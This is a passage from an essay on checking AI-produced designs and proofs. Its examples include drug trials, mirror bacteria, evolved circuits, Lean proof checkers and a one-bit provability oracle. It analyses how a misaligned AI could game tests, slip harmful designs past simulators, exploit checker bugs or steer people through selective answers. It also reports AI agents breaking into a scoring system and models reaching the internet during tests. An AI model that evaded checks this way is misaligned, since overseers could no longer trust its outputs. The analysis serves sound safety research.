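A program also runs on a processor that engineers designed to follow instructions exactly, whereas a chemical acts on living bodies, soil and air, which nobody designed and scientists only partly understand. Nobody can fully specify "harmless" for a chemical, because people haven't discovered every kind of harm. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerator coolants because many earlier coolants could poison people or catch fire. CFCs would have passed a specification that ruled out poisoning and fire. In 1974, two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer,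 which shields living things from ultraviolet light. By then factories had been making CFCs for decades, and nobody could collect the gas that had already escaped.

Product safety rules usually assume that the danger begins when a product leaves the factory. Korzekwa (2023) points out in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that a faulty brake line matters little to the public until the car is on public roads. Korzekwa argues that this assumption fails for advanced AI, which could do harm while developers are still testing it. The assumption also fails for some physical designs, because building the first one may be enough to cause harm.

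### When a test is safe

Building something and testing it is a safe way to check it if four conditions hold:

1. The harm is small in scale, even if the test goes badly.
2. It appears soon, before people have built or used much more of the thing.
3. People can recognize it, and tell it apart from what would have happened anyway.
4. They can reverse it, or at least stop it from continuing.

Few tests fully meet all four conditions. A prototype crash can kill the pilot, which is irreversible, but the harm ends there and engineers learn from it. Failing one condition is most dangerous when a test also fails another. Suppose a million people a year start taking a drug with a fatal side effect. If the effect takes a week to appear, about 20,000 people will have taken the drug before the first sign of trouble, compared with ten million if it takes ten years.

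### A drug found by AI

Drug trials test designs that nobody fully understands. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills patients within three to four years. AI identified the protein to block and generated the molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the protein to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Researchers then tested the drug in animals and in a trial with 78 healthy people.

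The next trial involved 71 patients. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report that 54 took one of three doses for 12 weeks, while 17 took a placebo. Depending on the dose, 72 to 83 percent of those on the drug had at least one adverse event, such as an illness or an abnormal test result, compared with 71 percent of those on the placebo. Without the placebo group, doctors might have confused the effects of the drug with those of the disease. Some patients stopped treatment, most often because of liver problems or diarrhea. Insilico Medicine (2025) says all the adverse events went away after treatment ended.

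Patients on the highest dose could forcibly breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. With only 17 or 18 patients in each group, these averages are quite uncertain. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a larger Phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient received a dose in September.

Each stage can reveal rarer harms than the one before. The table gives the chance that at least one patient in a group suffers a given side effect.

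| How often the side effect occurs | 54 patients | 1,000 patients | 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% | over 99.9% |

A trial of 54 patients would probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. But in a trial of 1,000, it would harm only about one patient, so expanding the trial in steps limits how many people are harmed while doctors learn about the risks. In practice, doctors need several cases to link the harm to the treatment, since one could be a coincidence.

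Nothing suggests that Insilico's AI had any harmful aim. If a misaligned AI had designed the drug, it could have chosen a molecule whose harm began years later, and a 12-week trial would not have found it. But a drug doesn't copy itself, so the harm would be limited to the people who took it, and factories could stop making it. About five million people worldwide have this disease, so the drug could harm far fewer people than something added to the water supply.

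AI can also produce designs faster than people can test them. Insilico says its projects reach a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months, instead of the usual two and a half to four years. But measuring the effects of 12 weeks of treatment on patients still takes at least 12 weeks, however quickly the drug was designed.

### An organism that scientists want nobody to build

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms, with left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed ones for DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse them. Nobody has made one, but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

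In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria. Some of them had long hoped to do so, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose a major risk. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems, and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check, depend on the handedness of molecules, so mirror bacteria would probably evade many of these defenses. The group could not rule out that the bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They describe their analysis as uncertain but think the burden of proof should fall on anyone who considers mirror bacteria safe.

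Even if the harm appeared soon and was easy to recognize, that would help very little. Bacteria reproduce, so a laboratory cannot limit the harm by making only a few. If a single cell and its descendants divided once a day, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 days. People also could not expect to reverse a release. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that developing and deploying countermeasures for all the affected species would probably be impossible.

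Adamala and colleagues also considered whether strong safeguards could make a mirror bacterium safe to build. Scientists could make it depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Once a safe version existed, somebody else could remove the safeguards fairly easily. The group therefore opposes creating even a carefully contained mirror bacterium.

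According to SBS's *'Existential threat'*, some experts say that many of the risks may become clear only if somebody creates mirror life. Creating it would therefore be the most informative experiment, but the 38 scientists want nobody to do so. Researchers can still learn a good deal by studying how immune systems respond to mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, published by the United Nations University, rates the risks of such molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

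The main objection comes from Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) argues that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. The group needed nearly four years to make one long protein fragment, and a cell has hundreds to thousands of components. Some of those components are less uniform in their handedness than proteins and DNA, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules. Zhu considers it premature to restrict basic research. Regulators could instead set a checkpoint for when scientists first assemble an ordinary self-reproducing cell from biological parts. Zhu thinks this would still leave time to act.

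The two sides disagree mostly about how early to stop, and neither proposes building a mirror organism to see what happens. Zhu accepts that a ban on creating anything that could endanger human health or the environment should be uncontroversial. Adamala and colleagues would allow most research on mirror molecules, but they want to prevent scientists from making certain key components of a mirror cell.

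### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of roughly five to six megatons, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about the legal fight over the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, uses the test as an example of incomplete modeling. The scientists' model left out a reaction of lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, and that reaction added a great deal of energy to the explosion.

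The test met two of the conditions well. The harm began at once, and many observers could tell from the flash that something had gone wrong. But the harm was much larger in scale than planned, and for some people it was irreversible. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) reports that fallout forced the evacuation of more than 230 people from three atolls and sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the atolls, Rongelap, became uninhabitable.

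The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* explains that the planners based many of their precautions, including ship positions, the exclusion zone and fallout estimates, on a predicted yield of five megatons. That one mistake therefore also undermined the precautions meant to protect people if the prediction was wrong. Similarly, a flaw shared by every barrier around a contained AI defeats them all.

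They could have set the zone by the most energy the fuel could release instead of the amount they expected. A bomb stops when its fuel runs out, so that limit holds even if the model of the explosion is wrong. Such a limit is harder to find for an organism that can feed and reproduce outside the laboratory.

### Circuits that worked for unknown reasons

The designers of Bravo thought they knew how their device worked, but some devices are made without anyone designing them. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an *evolutionary algorithm* to produce a circuit for telling a low tone from a high one. This kind of program tries out many random designs, keeps the best and makes altered copies of them for the next round. Thompson tested each design on a real chip, which he could rewire by loading a new configuration.

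After thousands of rounds, the circuit did the job well. A few of its cells had no connection that should have let them affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held those cells at a fixed value. It also did worse when he loaded the same configuration into another part of the chip. The algorithm's design relied on physical details of that piece of silicon, details that circuit designers ordinarily try to make irrelevant.

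Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran a similar experiment in 2002 to evolve an *oscillator*, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Some of the resulting circuits were radios that picked up signals from nearby computers and output those instead of generating their own. Others did oscillate, but Bird and Layzell had difficulty working out how. In a passage Korzekwa quotes, they report that replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 percent. The circuits also failed to oscillate in a simulation that included the stray electrical effects Bird and Layzell expected in the physical circuit.

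Both algorithms optimized only for a high score, yet they produced working objects that their builders couldn't explain. The radios also show that a successful test may establish little, since they would have stopped working if somebody had moved them away from the computers.

Selection can even produce designs that behave differently during a test. Korzekwa cites an experiment by Charles Ofria with small self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to remove any program that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each new variant in a separate test environment. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. This required no intent to deceive, because any program that copied slowly during the test survived, even if it copied quickly elsewhere. An AI that intended to deceive its testers could deliberately look for designs like these.

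### Simulating the design first

Engineers simulate bridges, aircraft and computer chips before building them, and they could do the same with an AI's designs. Simulation is safe for the world outside the computer and catches many bad designs cheaply. But a simulation contains only what its makers put into it. The Bravo scientists' model left out an important reaction, and Bird and Layzell's left out something their circuits needed to work.

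A misaligned designer makes such gaps more dangerous. Suppose a simulator wrongly passes one harmful design in 10,000. That is an excellent record for designs people make in good faith, but an AI that knew the simulator well could search a million harmful designs and submit any of the hundred or so that would pass.

Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and require proof. In their plan, an AI would hand over a biochemical design only if it was provably safe for humans, and machines that make DNA would not run without such a proof. But the proof would still be about a model, and the model could miss something important, as happened with lithium-7. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*, expects that people will eventually be able to build models that humans can audit and that capture the physical phenomena human well-being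 depends on. Such models would help a great deal, but they don't exist yet, and human biology is probably among the hardest things to model.

For now, simulation is most useful for checking designs whose physics people already know well. These include better turbine blades, lenses, antennas and building frames, among much else, but far fewer drugs and hardly any new organisms.

### Asking for understood parts

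People could tell the AI to use only components they already understand. A new water pump made of ordinary valves and motors is much easier to judge than one containing an unknown material.

But Thompson's circuit consisted entirely of standard cells on a commercial chip. It used these well-understood parts in a way nobody had planned for. Engineers avoid this in ordinary digital chips by following strict rules. For example, a clock synchronizes the parts so that small differences in timing don't matter. Builders would have to require the AI to follow such rules too, and give up any design that works better by breaking them.

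They can also check whether a design depends on hidden details by swapping its parts for nominally identical ones. The evolved oscillators would have failed this check. A design with a harmful effect that didn't depend on such details would still pass, so the check is better at catching fragile designs than hostile ones.

Restricting designs to parts that people understand helps least when the danger comes from how a design interacts with its surroundings. A mirror bacterium by itself would work just like its natural counterpart, and biologists would understand it about as well. The danger lies in how other living things would respond to it. The restriction therefore suits machines and electronics, whose surroundings people can largely control. It would allow a better pump, a more efficient factory or a cheaper solar panel made from familiar materials, but exclude inventions that rely on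 a newly discovered effect.

### Building a small version

Another approach, as in the drug trials, is to start small, watch the results and scale up in steps. This works when harm grows with size or with the number of people exposed, as it does for most drugs and for new batteries, engines and building materials. Alice could test the battery material she made from a 300-step recipe in one cell, inside a fireproof chamber, before anyone put it in a car. She would still have to be sure that the recipe made nothing more dangerous than a faulty battery.

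A small test is good evidence about a larger one only if little else changes between them. The United States had tested a large hydrogen device, Ivy Mike, before Bravo, but it used liquid hydrogen. Bravo used a solid fuel containing lithium, so the earlier success could not have revealed the mistake about lithium-7.

Some harms also appear only when a design is built above a certain size or has run for a long time. Testers can wait longer between steps, but this delays the benefits, and a misaligned designer could make the harm take longer to appear than they would be willing to wait. Things that reproduce have no small version to test.

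Some designs fall between a drug and a bacterium because they last but don't copy themselves. Zhu suggests that mirror-image enzymes could break down plastic waste, and would last longer than natural ones because living things cannot easily digest them. Zhu also warns that a very useful mirror molecule might become a pollutant. Engineers could safely test such an enzyme in a sealed tank and destroy what was left, but spreading it across an ocean would be much harder to undo, even if the tank test had gone well.

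### Declining the design

Refusing to build mirror bacteria seems to give up little. Their main proposed use is making mirror-image molecules for medicine and research, which chemists can make in other ways, according to Adamala and colleagues and the WHO. Scientists also seem to have listened. An article in Think Global Health expresses the belief that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped.

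But people first had to notice the danger. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) traces the first warnings to 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China all funded work on mirror life, some of it as recently as 2019. The first thorough study of the risks came out only in 2024. Those scientists knew what they were proposing to build and had decades to think about it, while a gatekeeper reviewing an unfamiliar design from an AI might have neither advantage.

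A general rule would rely less on spotting each danger. Operators could refuse to build anything that reproduces, anything they couldn't collect or destroy afterwards, and anything whose worst result they couldn't bound. This would still allow most machines, materials and medicines, provided people tested them in stages. It would rule out new microbes for cleaning up pollution and any attempt to alter the climate, though some of these might be safe and extremely valuable.

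Every laboratory also has to refuse, because a single one could release an organism that spreads around the world. Universal refusal is currently easier to maintain for mirror bacteria because creating them would take large investments and major technical advances. Ireland quotes the UN board's warning that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people would be able to try.

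## Mathematical proofs as output that a machine can check

A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof no matter who wrote it, so a proof needs no prototype or trial run. Operators who wanted to be as cautious as possible could therefore let a contained AI output only proofs.

### A box that answers with one bit

Yudkowsky took this idea to its limit in the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. The name comes from the standard axioms of set theory (ZF), from which mathematicians can derive most of their theorems. It works like this:

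1. People choose a theorem and write it in a formal language.
2. The AI, sealed in its box, writes a proof and passes it to a checker.
3. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.
4. Thermite destroys the checker, and nobody ever sees the proof.

He reaches this design through an imaginary argument between an optimist and a skeptic. The optimist starts with a question-answering AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon and restricts it further each time the skeptic objects, until it may send only a few bits, at a fixed time. The optimist suggests asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. The skeptic replies that a misaligned AI could use even this answer to steer people toward a future with another hostile AI in it. The optimist then proposes the proof checker, and the skeptic agrees that it might work.

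The policy question and the theorem both get a one-bit answer, but the AI has less control over the answer about the theorem. It can answer the policy question by naming the worse policy. For the theorem, it can only choose whether to supply a proof, because a sound checker won't output 1 if no proof exists.

The AI still has some influence. If it could prove all 20 theorems on a list, it could choose which proofs to withhold and so produce any of 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of success and failure. Operators can reduce this influence by fixing their whole list of questions in advance, so that a failure can't lead them to ask something the AI would prefer. A 0 doesn't mean the theorem is false, since the AI may have been unable or unwilling to prove it.

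Finally, the skeptic complains that the box is now useless. The optimist suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the skeptic asks how that would save the world.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 42 years of full-time work to read it.

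The next day, people who work on Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did so. They applied four tests that Xena, a blog about Lean, had set out nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

They first confirmed that the statement was right. Mathlib contains a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory have vetted. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

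if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even at s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined. People have to consider details like this when they vet a statement.

They then compiled the code, which means they had Lean process all of it. Sutherland (2026) logged in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without an error. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got identical copies of the *export*, a file that lists the elementary steps of the proof.

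The third test was whether the code proved that statement and not a different one. An author could redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that the last line looked like the Riemann hypothesis but meant something easier to prove. The community therefore put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out a one-line proof that added the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom.

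Finally, they checked the proof itself, which mathematicians had sought for 167 years. Lean has a *kernel*, a fairly small program that checks whether each proof is valid, and other people have written their own versions in other programming languages. The kernel and several of these independent checkers accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

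Nobody had read the full text, but people could trust it without trusting Alpöge or Claude, because the unread part couldn't change what the theorem meant and the checkers had tested every step of it. This example is about as favorable to Christiano's view of checking as any could be.

This case doesn't show that the provability oracle would be safe, because the people checking the proof didn't seal it away. The export is 61.6 gigabytes, or about 490 billion bits, while the oracle would release only one bit. The Lean and Mathlib communities also look forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an AI can choose among them. The checker protects readers from errors, but not from anything else an author might put into a text that people will study for years. Nothing suggests that Claude hid anything in this proof.

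### When the checker is wrong

All of this depends on the checkers being correct. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean and nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong.

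The disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026). Certain parts of a definition disappeared before the kernel examined them, so someone could put invalid content there. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

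Nanoda did perform the missing check, but Kumar had used a week-old copy with a different bug. The disproof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression the kernel never inspected. Two checkers with unrelated faults would rarely accept the same bad proof by accident. These two did because the proof exploited both faults, much as a capable system might look for a way through several barriers at once. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

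In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compared second checkers to a spare car that people tow everywhere but that won't start when they need it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is a good answer to Paulson, although these mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof submitted as genuine.

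Faults outside the kernel also matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a few lines of nonsense. The security firm had found a flaw in a function that extracts pieces of text. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Successful compilation alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the proof was correct.

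Compiling can also be dangerous, because Lean code may contain programs that run when it is compiled. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author first put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete files. The final checks of the Riemann proof avoided this risk by using the export, which contains no programs. A provability oracle would have to accept proofs only in that form.

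### Would an AI cheat at mathematics?

Sarma and Hay warned in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in mathematical software to manipulate its user. By 2026, AI had become very good at finding such flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol helped uncover a bug in Lean that year, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

The computer scientist Joachim Breitner works on Lean's checkers. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he says some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof. He had "not yet seen" an agent try this without being explicitly asked to, though he had seen publicity stunts that made it look as if one had.

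This is reassuring about Lean so far. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to learn how a program would score their work, and a proof checker is also such a program. A successful cheat might also be hard to notice. People were suspicious of the Collatz disproof because it was sensational. An invalid proof of a widely believed conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would attract less suspicion, and if the conjecture were true, no counterexample would expose the error.

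### Checkers that come with proofs

Breitner thought the real solution was a *verified* checker, one mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem. He first tried something easier, a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It handled much of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. For con-leche he wanted a single proof about the whole program, which people would need to check only once.

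Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a certain model built from sets. A contradiction can't be true in any model, so con-leche will never accept one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

The compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions could still contain mistakes. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. Rust has its own compiler, which is unlikely to contain the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is quite safe from this kind of error.

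Relying on con-leche still requires some trust. The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bad enough bug in the kernel could have let a faulty soundness proof through. Claude also wrote con-leche and found the proof that con-leche would check, so its work on the checker counts as untrusted labor in Carlsmith's sense. But people wrote two other checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, and both also accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to get past all three.

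Every checker also relies on the axioms. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that, for a large class of statements about whole numbers and sets of them, Lean can prove exactly what ordinary set theory can prove with two added assumptions. One is the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use routinely. The other is that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinities so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. So Lean assumes somewhat more than Yudkowsky's oracle does. Nobody has found a contradiction in these assumptions, but if there were one, an AI that found it could prove anything, and con-leche would accept the result.

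### What people still have to read

A checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a short example that appears to be Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement and someone would eventually investigate why. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse, because the proof succeeds and people have little reason to look for the mistake.

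The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had all the definitions. For other theorems, people may have to read a lot to learn what the statement means. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In October the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

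The author thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the theorem turned out to be provable, because a random mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning is sensible for honest errors, but an author who wanted to cheat would choose a mistake that left the theorem provable.

Readers also have to check which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

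### Correct and harmful

Even if the statement is right and the proof is valid, the result may be dangerous to publish. A checker establishes whether a result is true, but people can use some true results to do damage.

HAWK was a proposed method for *digital signatures*, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. It was designed to resist attack by future quantum computers and was far along in the evaluation for a future standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in the method itself, not just in code that implemented it. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026).

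The attack recovers a signer's secret key. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, explains that it roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. If an attacker had needed 2¹²⁸ steps to find a key, they would now need about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. The researchers demonstrated the attack in a few hours on a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. Doubling the size of the keys could restore the lost security, but it would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to the Chinese news site DoNews.

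Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did good. If it had come a few years later, after banks and governments had adopted HAWK, the same correct mathematics could have helped criminals forge signatures. Green finds it particularly concerning that the attack used well-known tools, because AI is well suited to this kind of work.

A more serious case followed in December. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries that affect some of the cryptography already in use. Officials said there was no immediate, widespread threat, but they didn't name the affected methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that the US government's new quantum-resistant standards are unaffected. The people who knew the details evidently thought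 the results too dangerous to publish, and being more certain that the results were correct gave them more reason to keep them secret.

The one-bit design can reveal that an attack exists without showing anyone how to carry it out. Suppose people could ask a provability oracle whether some short program recovers HAWK keys in fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A 1 would give HAWK's designers good reason to withdraw it. Criminals would also learn that an attack was worth looking for, but they would still have to find it. Many attacks work in practice even though nobody can prove that they must, so the oracle might return 0 for a badly broken scheme.

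### How useless is it?

The optimist in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests that such a box might take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. The skeptic doesn't deny that it could help mathematicians, but answers that progress in mathematics is one more contribution to a large pool, while countering the danger from other AI systems would take something much more decisive. If MIRI had always had the box, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field might have gained only a week or a month.

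"Useless" therefore means "not a pivotal act". *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, research on producing it would "immediately trump everything else". His example is aliens who promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a difficult problem about whole numbers. He thought it might be possible to build a "shallow" AI for such a task that relied on a vast memory and deep search, without understanding mathematics the way people do.

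AI has since become much better at mathematics. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. This completed a well-known list of 100 theorems that people had been trying to formalize for 20 years (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, which is the dialogue's example, came next.

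None of these results made the world safer from other AI systems, so the skeptic's question about the Riemann hypothesis still has no good answer. The most famous result came from Claude, which is not a shallow prover but a general model that also writes software and talks to people. Several Claude models reached the internet during security tests in 2026. If the AI systems that are best at mathematics continue to be general ones, a box for a mathematical oracle will have to hold a general system.

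However, "useless" is too strong for anyone who hopes to accumulate modest gains. People can already state what it means for encryption to be secure or for a program not to crash, and AI has proved both kinds of property for real software. With Con-leche, for example, people wanted a theorem about a proof checker, Claude proved it, and the result makes every later proof easier to trust. But they also needed the program Claude had written, so more than a single bit had to leave the box.

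### Designs that the AI cannot choose

The provability oracle could confirm that a design with certain properties exists without revealing the design. One proposal for safely extracting the design is to leave the AI no choice about what the design looks like.

It uses *interactive proofs*, in which a checker asks unpredictable questions instead of reading a finished proof. For example, a color-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and a friend claims that the colors differ. The color-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who sees the difference is always right, while one who is bluffing is right half the time. After 20 rounds, a bluffer has about a one-in-a-million chance of having answered correctly every time.

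Computer scientists have proved that a fast checker can use this kind of questioning to confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. That includes claims that *no* design of a certain kind exists, which are often much harder to confirm with a short written proof.

People could then extract a design one binary digit at a time:

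1. They write an exact specification, and the AI proves what the shortest possible length is for a design that meets it.
2. They ask whether any valid design of that length begins with 0. If the AI proves that one does, they write down 0. If it proves that none does, they write down 1.
3. They ask the same question about the next digit, keeping the digits they already have, and continue to the end.

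The result is the first valid design in numerical order. Ordinarily, a 10,000-bit message would let the AI choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Here the AI can only help with all 10,000 questions or stop at one of them, which leaves it about 13 bits of influence over the digits. Suppose that one valid design in a million contains a hidden danger. A misaligned AI with a free choice could pick such a design every time, but the first valid design in numerical order probably wouldn't contain the danger.

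The specification still has to be good. Asking for the shortest design may even make a weak specification more dangerous, because the shortest program that meets the water engineers' first specification may well be one that always sets the dose to 0.

Nobody knows how much extra computation the AI would need to answer the checker's questions, and it could be far too much. The AI could also answer some requests and deliberately fail at others to lead people toward a plan it preferred. The proposal treats this as a possibly fatal problem and suggests two remedies. One is to replace an AI that seems to be holding back, but people would then have to judge how hard a question is for a system more capable than they are. The other is to commit to a sequence of questions in advance, which requires people to have most of a plan already.

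The clearest uses of this approach are proving theorems, designing hardware and software to a specification, finding security flaws and breaking codes. The proposal describes these as possible but probably not pivotal, and the last two would help attackers as much as defenders. Advanced molecular machines might be pivotal, but someone would first have to specify mathematically what such a machine should do and how to build it, and it is unclear whether anyone can.

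### Who chooses the theorems?

Both designs are hard to use because people have to know exactly what to ask. The skeptic says that MIRI's researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems are worth proving, and that they very rarely have a precise statement but no idea whether it is true.

The optimist's last suggestion is to let the AI propose the theorems. It might outline a new framework for building safe AI and prove that the framework has certain properties. The skeptic objects that this gives the AI a rich channel again. The checker would confirm only the properties that the AI chose to mention, so even if every theorem were true and every proof valid, the framework could still contain a trick that let the AI take control of whatever people built with it.

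Operators could accept suggestions only for theorems whose importance they understood independently. This would work well in much of mathematics, where people stated many conjectures long before AI could prove any of them. It would work less well in a new field, where choosing the right definitions is a large part of the discovery. Researchers who want AI to choose them would have to judge its choices themselves. The 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups suggest that researchers may not do so even when every definition is already in textbooks.
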